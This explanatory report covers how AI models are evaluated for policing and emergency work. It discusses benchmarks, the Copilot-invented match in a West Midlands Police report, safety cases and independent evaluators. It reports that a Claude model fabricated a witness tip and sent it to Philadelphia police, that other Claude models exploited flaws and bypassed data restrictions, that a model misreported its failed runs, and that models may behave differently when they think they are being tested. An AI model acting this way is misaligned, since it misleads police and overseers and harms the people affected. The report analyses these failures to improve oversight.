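In that round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment would probably have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the code ran.

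The 17-point gap is imprecise because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two bad results can move an average a long way. The tasks are also specific to one research organisation, and another employer might find the two models equal, or find GPT-6.2 Astra better. This is a reason for each employer to test the models on its own work, since all of them would have got the same result from the index.

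Even within the index, the model with the higher overall score can score lower in a particular domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer who wanted help with code and chose by overall score would have picked the one that scored lower in that domain.

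### Familiar genes and unfamiliar questions

A model's training text also affects where its performance will hold. AssayBench, a benchmark from the biotechnology company Genentech, uses laboratory screens, which test many genes to find the ones that influence some outcome. The model has to predict the top 100 genes in each screen. Genentech's *Gene-set bias* measures how far these predictions lean towards particular families of genes. It is the share of the predicted genes that belong to a family minus the share of the true top 100 that do. If 30 of a model's 100 predicted genes controlled cell division and 12 of the true top 100 did, the bias would be 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

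GPT models named too many of these cell-division genes, while Gemini models named too many genes involved in an organism's development. All the models named too many genes linked to disease, probably because so much of their training text is about those genes.

This bias can be mistaken for skill, because a model that favours famous disease genes will score well in a screen where those genes really are the important ones, however poorly it interprets the experiment. In a screen of obscure genes, the same bias fills the list with wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' finding that every model was less accurate about little-studied genes is consistent with this. An average score over well-known diseases may therefore be a poor guide for a hospital that wants help with rare ones. Given the differences between GPT and Gemini models, the best choice may also vary with the kind of screen.

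For an emergency dispatcher or a poisons adviser, what a model does when it can't answer a question correctly can matter even more than how many questions it can answer. Suppose two models can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. On the other ten, one guesses wrong every time and the other declines to answer. A benchmark that counts only correct answers scores both at 90%. In a less familiar field where each can answer only 40 of 100 correctly, both would score 40%, but the first would give 60 wrong answers and the second none.

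A model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer correctly may also differ between domains. In Shang and colleagues' tests, models often declined to answer one kind of genomics question but rarely declined another, which GPT-4o almost always got wrong without web access. Results from the first kind alone would have made the models seem suitably cautious. A useful test therefore reports wrong answers and declined answers separately for each kind of question the user expects to ask.

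### The case for expecting transfer

Despite these examples of failed transfer, general-purpose models improve at many things at once, and a model that leads in mathematics is seldom very poor at biology. This makes a single index of ability possible. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

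The differences between fields look small compared with that pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics, four points above its overall score, and its score for software engineering was two points below its overall score. If the scales are comparable, four points is about three and a half months of progress. On this view, a buyer unsure whether a model suits its field could wait for the next release.

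Models that improve in one domain tend to improve in others. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. OpenAI reports that it also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, which covers 11 fields as different as chip design and law, though Kan and colleagues found it weak at software engineering.

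Specialised training doesn't always help. The ordinary Gemma 3 did better on gene knowledge than the version Google had trained for medicine, and general-purpose models beat a specialised DNA model at recognising short protein-binding patterns. If broad ability can make up for a lack of specialist training, a good score elsewhere is at least some evidence that a model will perform adequately in forensic work.

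A correlation across benchmarks is enough evidence to draw up a shortlist. A laboratory with time to test three models should probably start with three that do well in most fields. Relying on one of them without testing it would require stronger evidence.

One reason is that correlations shrink among similar models. Suppose that across every model of the past few years, an index has a correlation of 0.9 with scores on some specialist job. That is very high, and much of it comes from the fact that old models are bad at everything. A buyer chooses among the current leaders, whose index scores may vary only a quarter as much. If r is the original correlation and u is the narrower spread divided by the wider one, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the new correlation is:

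ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²) = (0.9 × 0.25)/√(0.19 + 0.0506) ≈ 0.46

The index then accounts for only about 21% of the variation in scores on the job, down from 81%. A gap like the 17 points Epoch found between its top two models would not be surprising.

A correlation between two tests also shows only whether models that do better on one tend to do better on the other, but a public body needs to know how well a model will do. On GeneBench-Pro, a genomics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 12.0%. The Remote Labor Index tests models on paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 on this index. Opus 4.8 scored higher on both tests, which is mild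 evidence that results transfer, though two models would rank in the same order half the time by chance. But someone who knew only the genomics scores could not have predicted that both models would fail more than nine in ten freelance projects.

Models sometimes rank differently even on two tests within the same field. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 on physics problems with a stated calculation but lost to it on physics research projects, where both scored more than 60 points lower. Even if scores on the two tests were perfectly correlated, a laboratory could not have predicted a fall of that size from the correlation alone.

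An average can also hide a poor score in the field that matters most. Mowshowitz quotes SemiAnalysis's results for the part of GDPx that tests whether a model behaves as it should, for example by asking permission before it acts and keeping personal data private. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, although Epoch's index rates them equally and Fable did better on Epoch's own work. For a police force that holds victims' records, this field could outweigh the other ten.

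A correlation between scores in other fields cannot be assumed to hold for DNA mixtures. Mathematics and software engineering have many benchmarks, so researchers can measure how closely scores in the two move together. To do the same for DNA mixtures, someone would first have to score several models on a good number of crime-laboratory cases, and a laboratory that had those scores would no longer need the index.

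## Records of use in policing, emergency and other public-safety work

An organisation that already uses a model can examine the results in its own work instead of relying on a test score from another field. Some of the fullest public records of such results come from policing, and the most detailed ones describe failures.

### What records of use can measure

An incident report describes a single failure. In an inspection, an outside body reads the documents, interviews the people involved and works out what they did. An audit checks a set of cases against a standard, whether or not anyone has complained about them. All three can reveal how a model's mistake got into a decision, which a benchmark can't do because nobody acts on the answers.

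Incident reports are a poor guide to how often errors happen. The number of reported errors is roughly the number of uses, times the error rate, times the share of errors that someone notices and reports. Suppose a police force reports five errors by an AI model in a year. If its staff used the model 10,000 times and reported half of all errors, there were ten errors, or one in every 1,000 uses. If they used it 1,000 times and reported only one error in 20, there were 100 errors, or one in every ten uses. A force that checks its work carefully may also report more errors than a careless one, and so look worse.

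Success stories have the opposite bias, because organisations prefer to publicise projects that went well. The industry body techUK based its survey of AI in the police forces of England and Wales on public case studies, reports and procurement data. Such a survey can show what forces have bought and what they like about it, but forces have little reason to publish case studies of tools they dropped.

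An audit of randomly chosen cases can measure an error rate, though only for the kinds of error that the auditors would recognise.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans present. Three weeks earlier, the city's safety advisory group had decided, on the advice of West Midlands Police, that visiting fans should get no tickets. Such groups, which include the council, the police and others, advise on safety at an event, and the council can then attach conditions to the event's safety certificate.

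The decision caused a national row, and the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine it. The chief inspector's report, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), draws on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the key meetings. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds evidence the police and the council gave to members of Parliament.

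The force had good reason to worry about the match. In early September it received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including a call for people in some communities to "arm themselves". It first planned to let the visiting fans attend, but changed its mind after studying the disorder around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 and meeting Dutch police by video on 1 October.

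The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October. After heavy public criticism, its chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing before the ban was reconsidered on 24 October. The resulting report said that the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against the London club West Ham United. No such match took place. Someone involved told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

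It was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed.

| What the police report claimed | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The claim ran several sources together and wrongly presented the result as fact |
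| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and Muslim residential areas are mostly elsewhere |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
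| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The river claim is arguably worse than the invented match, because it turned the victim into the attacker.

Copilot produced the West Ham match, and the Home Affairs Committee describes the police report's false claims about the fans' behaviour as partly AI-generated. People probably made some of the mistakes without Copilot's help. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris, and the chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". A reader of the report couldn't have told that error from one made by Copilot. A rule against using AI would have kept the West Ham match out of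 the report, but it might not have prevented the error about the 5,000 officers.

### Whether the false match led to the ban

OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents that is labelled "AI generated", attributes the ban to false information from Copilot. The dates make this doubtful, because the group made its decision on 16 October, after two spoken briefings, and the West Ham match appeared in the written report for the meeting eight days later.

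The group had received other claims from AI searches earlier. On 9 October its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The gold commander, the officer in overall charge of the operation, replied the next day with a letter about the disorder in Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. The police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they spoke to the group on 16 October, but the chair had already received them in writing. Cooke also thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

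The false claims about Amsterdam therefore probably mattered more than the invented match. The force's view of what had happened there was the "tipping point" in its decision to oppose visiting fans, whereas the match could at most have helped to keep a ban already in place. But the records don't show what the group would have decided with accurate information. The risk of disorder was real, and the police might have recommended the ban anyway.

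Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to give too much weight to evidence that the visiting fans were dangerous. A language model can make this bias worse if the question assumes the answer. For example, asking what trouble a club's supporters caused at their last match in Britain assumes that there was such a match and that there was trouble. In the quantum computing tests, even the best model failed to correct about a third of the false premises. Investigators need the exact wording of a query to tell whether a model invented something unprompted or in response to a leading question.

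The request for more detail may also have contributed. The written report contained far more material than the spoken briefings, and more errors. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for justification afterwards, which gave the police a chance to strengthen their case. Such a request puts even an honest officer under pressure to find more supporting facts, which a chatbot can supply in seconds.

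### Who checked what

Several people and bodies could have caught the mistake before or soon after the report reached the group.

The force has a dedicated intelligence structure for validating information, but some of the material in the report never went through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. The silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan, wrote the report, and Cooke found that the most senior level of the force appeared to have approved it.

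The force had also asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to review its intelligence and decision-making. That review is dated 21 October, so it couldn't have covered a report the police submitted two days later.

The advisory group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the group largely trusted what it received. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the group's members wouldn't want to second-guess the police, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the West Ham error in a few minutes.

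In a letter to the committee on 20 November, the area's elected Police and Crime Commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, raised no concerns about the evidence. At a hearing in December, the commissioner was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

Each of these reviewers had some reason to think that another had done the checking. The group could assume that a police report contained validated intelligence, and senior officers could assume that their staff had confirmed the facts. Adding another approver to a chain like this does little good unless that person checks the original source.

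Missing records made the later inquiries harder. Nobody recorded the video meeting with the Dutch police. The officer who attended turned handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away. Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, so it is impossible to say how much of the false picture came from a misunderstanding in that meeting. For several key documents, the inspectors also received no evidence that officers had made notes at the time.

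### Two denials and a correction

Parliament asked about AI before the force admitted using it. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that the reference to the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January 2026 he returned, said that the force did not use AI, and blamed a Google search. Six days later he wrote to apologise and to correct his account, saying that the reference had come from Copilot.

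The committee concluded that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the staff involved did not at first tell senior officers about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised Guildford's lack of "professional curiosity" after a direct question about AI five weeks earlier. A force can't reliably answer such questions if its staff can use a chatbot without recording it in the file.

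Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that on 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament she no longer had confidence in the chief constable, Guildford. He then stepped down under mounting pressure, according to Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The acting chief constable apologised to members of the local Jewish community, whom the force had failed to consult before recommending the ban.

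The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It is also investigating whether a senior officer failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and whether Guildford failed to ensure that it was properly scrutinised. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Its announcement says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the decision on the ban was made earlier, on 16 October.

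Responsibility for the ban is also disputed. The Police and Crime Commissioner insisted that it was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that the advisory group was accountable. The Home Affairs Committee held the council finally responsible but called the police contribution the main driver of the ban. Cooke thought the police had argued so strongly that the group had little or no choice. The body formally responsible therefore had no independent view of the evidence, and the police, who had gathered it, could say the decision was not theirs.

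The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Instead of a ban, the inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence or risk assessment produced with AI, and that advisory group members declare when they have used AI.

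Few police documents get this much attention. The committee does not normally examine individual forces' operational decisions, but made an exception because of the public interest. If Copilot had invented a match in a report on an uncontroversial fixture, quite possibly nobody would have noticed. The case is strong evidence of how such an error can get through, but it can't be used to estimate how many others have.

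### A false murder tip from a test

A model can also affect a public body that never chose to use it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which its Claude model visited randomly selected web pages, generated a task someone might do on each one and did it. One page described a real killing and had a form for people with information. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

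The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, many of which are harmless. A false witness statement can send detectives after someone who doesn't exist or cast suspicion on a person who lives nearby, even though it doesn't destroy anything in the way that deleting a file does. The instructions relied on the model to recognise that kind of harm, and the model either failed to recognise it or went ahead anyway. A harness that stopped every form from leaving the test environment would not have depended on the model's judgement.

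The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Spam filters don't check whether a tip is true, so one that discards a false tip because of how it looks may also discard a real one.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its own account on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies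 must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and others, including some in which Claude exploited software flaws or bypassed restrictions on data. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins to outside systems it had disclosed earlier. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and says it is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

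The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was describing what happened and the police were also concerned about what could have happened. Investigators of industrial accidents record near misses because the same action can be harmless one day and serious the next. For a body that handles tips, the more useful measure is how bad the result would have been if an officer had believed the message.

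According to Fortune, Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The Philadelphia case doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction blocked the model and inventing a witness was the easiest way to complete the task it had set itself. A test of whether a model respects restrictions could therefore miss this failure. Testers would also need to check what a model does when a form is open to anyone and the only honest choice is to leave it blank.

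Anthropic could reconstruct the event because it had kept its logs, and the police could confirm it because they had kept the tip. The inspectors in Birmingham had no such record of the meeting with the Dutch police. But logs help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic did not find the tip for 72 days. Until then, the police had no practical way to learn that a machine had written it. Other tip lines would be in the same position.

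The false details in both cases were also unremarkable. Football clubs regularly play each other, and witnesses often recall seeing someone near a street. An officer who checked only strange-looking claims would probably have missed both errors.

### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Officers write reports every day, while intelligence searches are occasional. Some departments draft these reports with Axon's Draft One, which saved no time in the New Hampshire trial.

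To learn how often a report-drafting tool introduces errors, a police department has to keep the recording, the unedited draft and the final report. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 drafts contain a false detail and officers correct 60 of them, leaving 20 final reports with errors. A year later, the tool makes just as many errors, but officers have come to trust it and correct only 20 of the 80 drafts, leaving 60 reports with errors. If the department has kept only the recordings and final reports, it can see that errors have tripled, but not whether the software got worse or officers are checking less. It needs to know which, because it would deal with worse software by complaining to the supplier and with weaker checking by improving supervision.

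The untouched draft also matters in individual cases. If a report includes a threat by a suspect and the recording is unclear, a court may want to know whether the officer remembered the threat or merely left the software's sentence in place. The court can't tell from the final text. The drawback of keeping every draft is that defence lawyers may ask for all of them and use harmless changes to attack an honest officer. But without the drafts, the officer's signature shows only that the officer accepted each sentence, not where it came from.

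When the software's draft is missing, a supervisor's review is unlikely to make up for it, because even experienced supervisors can't tell which reports the software wrote. Comparing every report with its recording would take more time than the tool could save, so checking a random sample is more realistic. The department could also focus on the sentences that would matter most in court, such as those about threats, weapons or consent to a search.

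### Sorting calls from the public

UK police forces also use AI to sort non-emergency calls, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). In November 2026 the committee began to examine whether this and other police technologies deliver the intended benefits. Its announcement includes no figures on how well the sorting works and does not specify whether it uses general-purpose models.

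Overall accuracy is nearly useless for measuring how well a system identifies urgent calls. Suppose a police force gets 10,000 calls a month on its non-emergency line, and 50 of them are actually urgent. A system that put every call in the routine queue would be right 99.5% of the time and miss all 50. The force needs to know what share of the urgent calls the system caught and how many routine calls it wrongly moved to the front.

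The missed calls are difficult to count. If the system misses ten of the 50 urgent calls, the routine queue contains 9,960 calls, of which ten are urgent. A supervisor who reviewed a random 500 calls from that queue would have about a 60% chance of finding no urgent ones. Complaints won't reveal all of the missed calls, because some callers will ring the emergency number instead and others will give up. The force could link the routine calls to later emergency calls from the same number or address, and review more of the calls that were hard for the system to classify.

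The force could also let the system sort calls in the background for a few months while staff continue to make the decisions, then compare the two sets of choices before anyone relied on the system. Where the choices differed, someone would still have to find out which was right, because call handlers miss urgent calls too.

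## Building a safety argument from test results

An ambulance service that has run a model in the background for a few months may have the developer's benchmark scores, its own comparison with staff decisions and perhaps results from a small trial. Someone still has to make a safety case, which is an argument that these results show the model is safe enough to use on real calls.

### The parts of a safety case

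In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare bodies and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

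The objectives and scope make up the claim, which should name the system, the job and the conditions. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers often leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that places test evidence beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. An ambulance service would make the same mistake if it claimed that a model is safe for emergency calls because it passed a medical exam, without explaining why the exam result supports that claim.

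A case also rests on assumptions, such as next year's calls being similar to last year's. A defeater is a specific doubt that would break the case if justified. It may contradict the claim, discredit a piece of evidence or break the link between the two. For example, a wrong answer key discredits a test score. Even if the answer key is right, testing on typed descriptions instead of phone calls weakens the link between the score and the claim.

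According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), an unresolved defeater shows where a safety case needs more evidence or argument, but doesn't mean that the case will fail. That is a sensible rule for a draft, but before the model is deployed, somebody has to decide which unresolved doubts are serious enough to stop deployment.

### A case for an emergency-call model

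Dispatchers commonly ask structured questions about symptoms to decide how urgent a medical call is. *DispatchMAS*, a paper on AI agents for emergency medical services, says this is hard because callers may be distressed or vague, or may speak a different language from the dispatcher. Earlier studies found that existing methods miss some time-critical conditions, such as cardiac arrest.

Suppose a model reads a live transcript of each emergency call and suggests one of five priority levels, and the dispatcher decides which to assign. The service might claim that in its own control room, for medical calls in English, dispatchers who see the suggestions under-prioritise life-threatening calls no more often than dispatchers who don't. The claim is a comparison because dispatchers already make mistakes without the model, and no amount of testing could show that the model will never contribute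 to a death. If the service already under-prioritises many urgent calls, matching current practice is a low standard. The service could then add a fixed limit, for example that the model itself suggests too low a priority for fewer than 1% of life-threatening calls.

The argument has at least six steps.

| Step | Evidence for it | What benchmark scores add | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
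| The transcript is accurate | Real recordings, including bad lines and panicking callers | Nothing, if the benchmark uses typed text | The software drops "not" from "he's not breathing" |
| The model knows which symptoms are dangerous | Medical questions and written cases | A lot, especially if the score is low | It recognises textbook terms but not a caller's own words |
| It rarely suggests too low a priority | Past calls with known outcomes | A little | The past calls include too few rare emergencies |
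| Dispatchers overrule bad suggestions | Simulated shifts with planted errors | Nothing | Busy staff accept whatever is on the screen |
| The service can cope if the model stops working | Drills in which it fails mid-shift | Nothing | Staff are out of practice with the ordinary questions |
| The first five steps stay true | Version records and regular retests | Nothing | The supplier changes the model without notice |

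Benchmarks are most useful for the second step, and a bad score is more informative than a good one. For example, a model that doesn't know the signs of a stroke is unsuitable, however good the transcripts and the staff are.

Tests on real patients come closer to the third step. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the decisions of 25 doctors on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. This percentage counts all disagreements equally, although putting a dying patient in the lowest category is far worse than rating a sprained ankle one level too urgent. The study also reported weighted kappa, which gives more weight to large disagreements. The same two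 models scored about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a safety case, the service would want a separate count of the most urgent patients whom the model rated too low.

Emergency department data are only a rough match for phone calls, since a doctor in the department can look at the patient. Many studies match the job even less closely. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, used real conversations because most earlier studies of triage by language models had used simulated cases.

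The service can also design the system so that less depends on the model. If the caller answers "no" to "is he breathing?", ordinary software can give the call top priority whatever the model suggests. Engineers can test this rule on every input because there are so few. The difficult part of the safety argument is then the calls that no simple rule would catch, such as a heart attack that the caller describes as indigestion.

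### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose the model handles 300 past life-threatening calls and never suggests too low a priority. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails on a share p of such calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

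When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 cases without a failure supports a failure rate of no more than about 1%. The service would need about 3,000 such cases to support a limit of 0.1%, and about 30,000 to support 0.01%. A single failure in n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so with one failure the service would need about 470 cases to support the 1% limit.

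Only life-threatening calls count towards n here. If one call in 20 is life-threatening, the service must go through about 6,000 calls to find 300 life-threatening ones, and about 600,000 to find 30,000.

The same reasoning underlies a classic argument about aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Testing would take, on average, more than a million years to produce one failure with a single system, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise warned that the reliability people demand of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood later described the levels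 that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

An emergency-call model is easier to test than a flight-control system because the service doesn't need a one-in-a-billion failure rate and can run stored calls through the model much faster than they came in. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for a one-in-a-billion failure rate falls to about 32 years. If the system receives one input a month, it falls to 16 days.

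They also warn that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. If clinicians need ten minutes to agree on the right priority for a call, 30,000 calls will take 5,000 hours. The clinicians' mistakes can also outnumber the model's. A model that fails once in 10,000 calls should fail about three times in 30,000. If the clinicians misjudge one call in 500, the answer key will contain about 60 errors, and someone would have to separate these from the model's failures.

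The bound applies only if the cases are independent and representative of real work. Twenty calls about the same motorway crash provide little more evidence than one. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 50 written cases in ten categories. Even a perfect score on all 50 would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. The categories averaged five cases each, and a perfect score on five cases would be compatible with a failure rate of 45%. The team also wrote the cases instead of sampling them from patient records, so neither figure could be applied directly to a hospital's patients.

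### Whether a dispatcher's review is enough

A supplier may argue that the model's mistakes don't matter much because a person makes the decision. The strength of that argument depends on how many of the mistakes the person catches. If the model is wrong on 2% of 10,000 life-threatening calls, it makes 200 errors. If dispatchers catch 90% of them, 20 calls still get the wrong priority. If they catch only 60%, 80 calls do.

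The catch rate may also fall as the model improves, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. If a better model is wrong on 1% of calls and dispatchers catch 60% of its errors, errors remain on 0.4% of calls, twice the rate for the worse model with more alert staff.

Neither the Oxford trial of medical advice nor the study of senior officers reading AI-drafted police reports measured how often trained dispatchers catch AI errors, so a service whose safety case relies on human review needs to measure that rate.

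It could do this by planting wrong suggestions in simulated calls. If dispatchers catch all of 30 planted errors, then by the 3/n rule they probably miss no more than about 10%. If the model has also handled 150 test calls without an error, that supports an error rate of at most 2%. Multiplying the two gives a rate of uncaught errors of at most 0.2% from 180 cases, whereas a direct test of the model and dispatcher together would need 1,500.

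This shortcut works only if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones, and if the model made none in testing, the testers have to guess what its errors look like. Dispatchers may also pay more attention in a drill than they do at four in the morning. Combining two separate 95% bounds lowers the confidence too, because the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 90%.

The service also can't assume that dispatchers who get 90% of calls right on their own will catch 90% of the model's mistakes. A call that misleads the model, like the heart attack described as indigestion, may well mislead a dispatcher too. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to a popular way of making software safer, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs, but Butler and Finelli found no good way to justify that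 assumption at very high levels of reliability.

Dispatchers can also make things worse by overruling good suggestions. If they wrongly lower the priority of 1% of the 9,800 calls the model got right, that adds 98 wrong decisions, nearly five times as many as the 20 errors the alert reviewers missed. To reduce this risk, dispatchers could choose a priority before seeing the model's suggestion and send both to a supervisor if they differ. This takes a few seconds and some of a supervisor's time, but it keeps the first human judgement independent of the model.

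### When old evidence stops counting

A clean run of 300 calls is evidence about one version of a model. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero after any update, even one that only fixes a known fault, because fixing the answers to one kind of call can change the answers to others.

But the service doesn't have to repeat all the work. If clinicians have already agreed on the right priority for 3,000 stored calls, the service can run the new version on the same calls and look only at those where the suggestion has changed. OpenAI uses a similar method before it releases a model, replaying past conversations to estimate how the new model will behave, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). The service would have to keep adding new calls to the collection and keep it away from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model until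 it got those 3,000 right.

Changing the harness can affect performance as much as changing the model, as the 30-point difference on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles showed. For the ambulance service, a harness change could be different transcription software, a reworded instruction or a limit on how much of a long call the model can read.

The calls also change. A heatwave, a new drug in circulation or the closure of a local clinic can alter the mix of cases. The model may affect the calls too, because dispatchers who come to rely on it may ask fewer questions. The transcripts it receives would then contain less information than the ones it was tested on.

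A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only a finished model.

Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests. An ambulance service should decide in advance which events will make it do the same, because managers who depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it running.

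### Who should check the case

The people who built or bought a model have an interest in believing its safety case, so someone else should look for flaws in the argument. That reviewer needs to understand the subject, see the raw evidence and be free to publish unfavourable findings. Agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 show how hard it is to meet all three conditions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include expertise in testing leading models and holding no shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings,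 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the two assessors' terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication rules.

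| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
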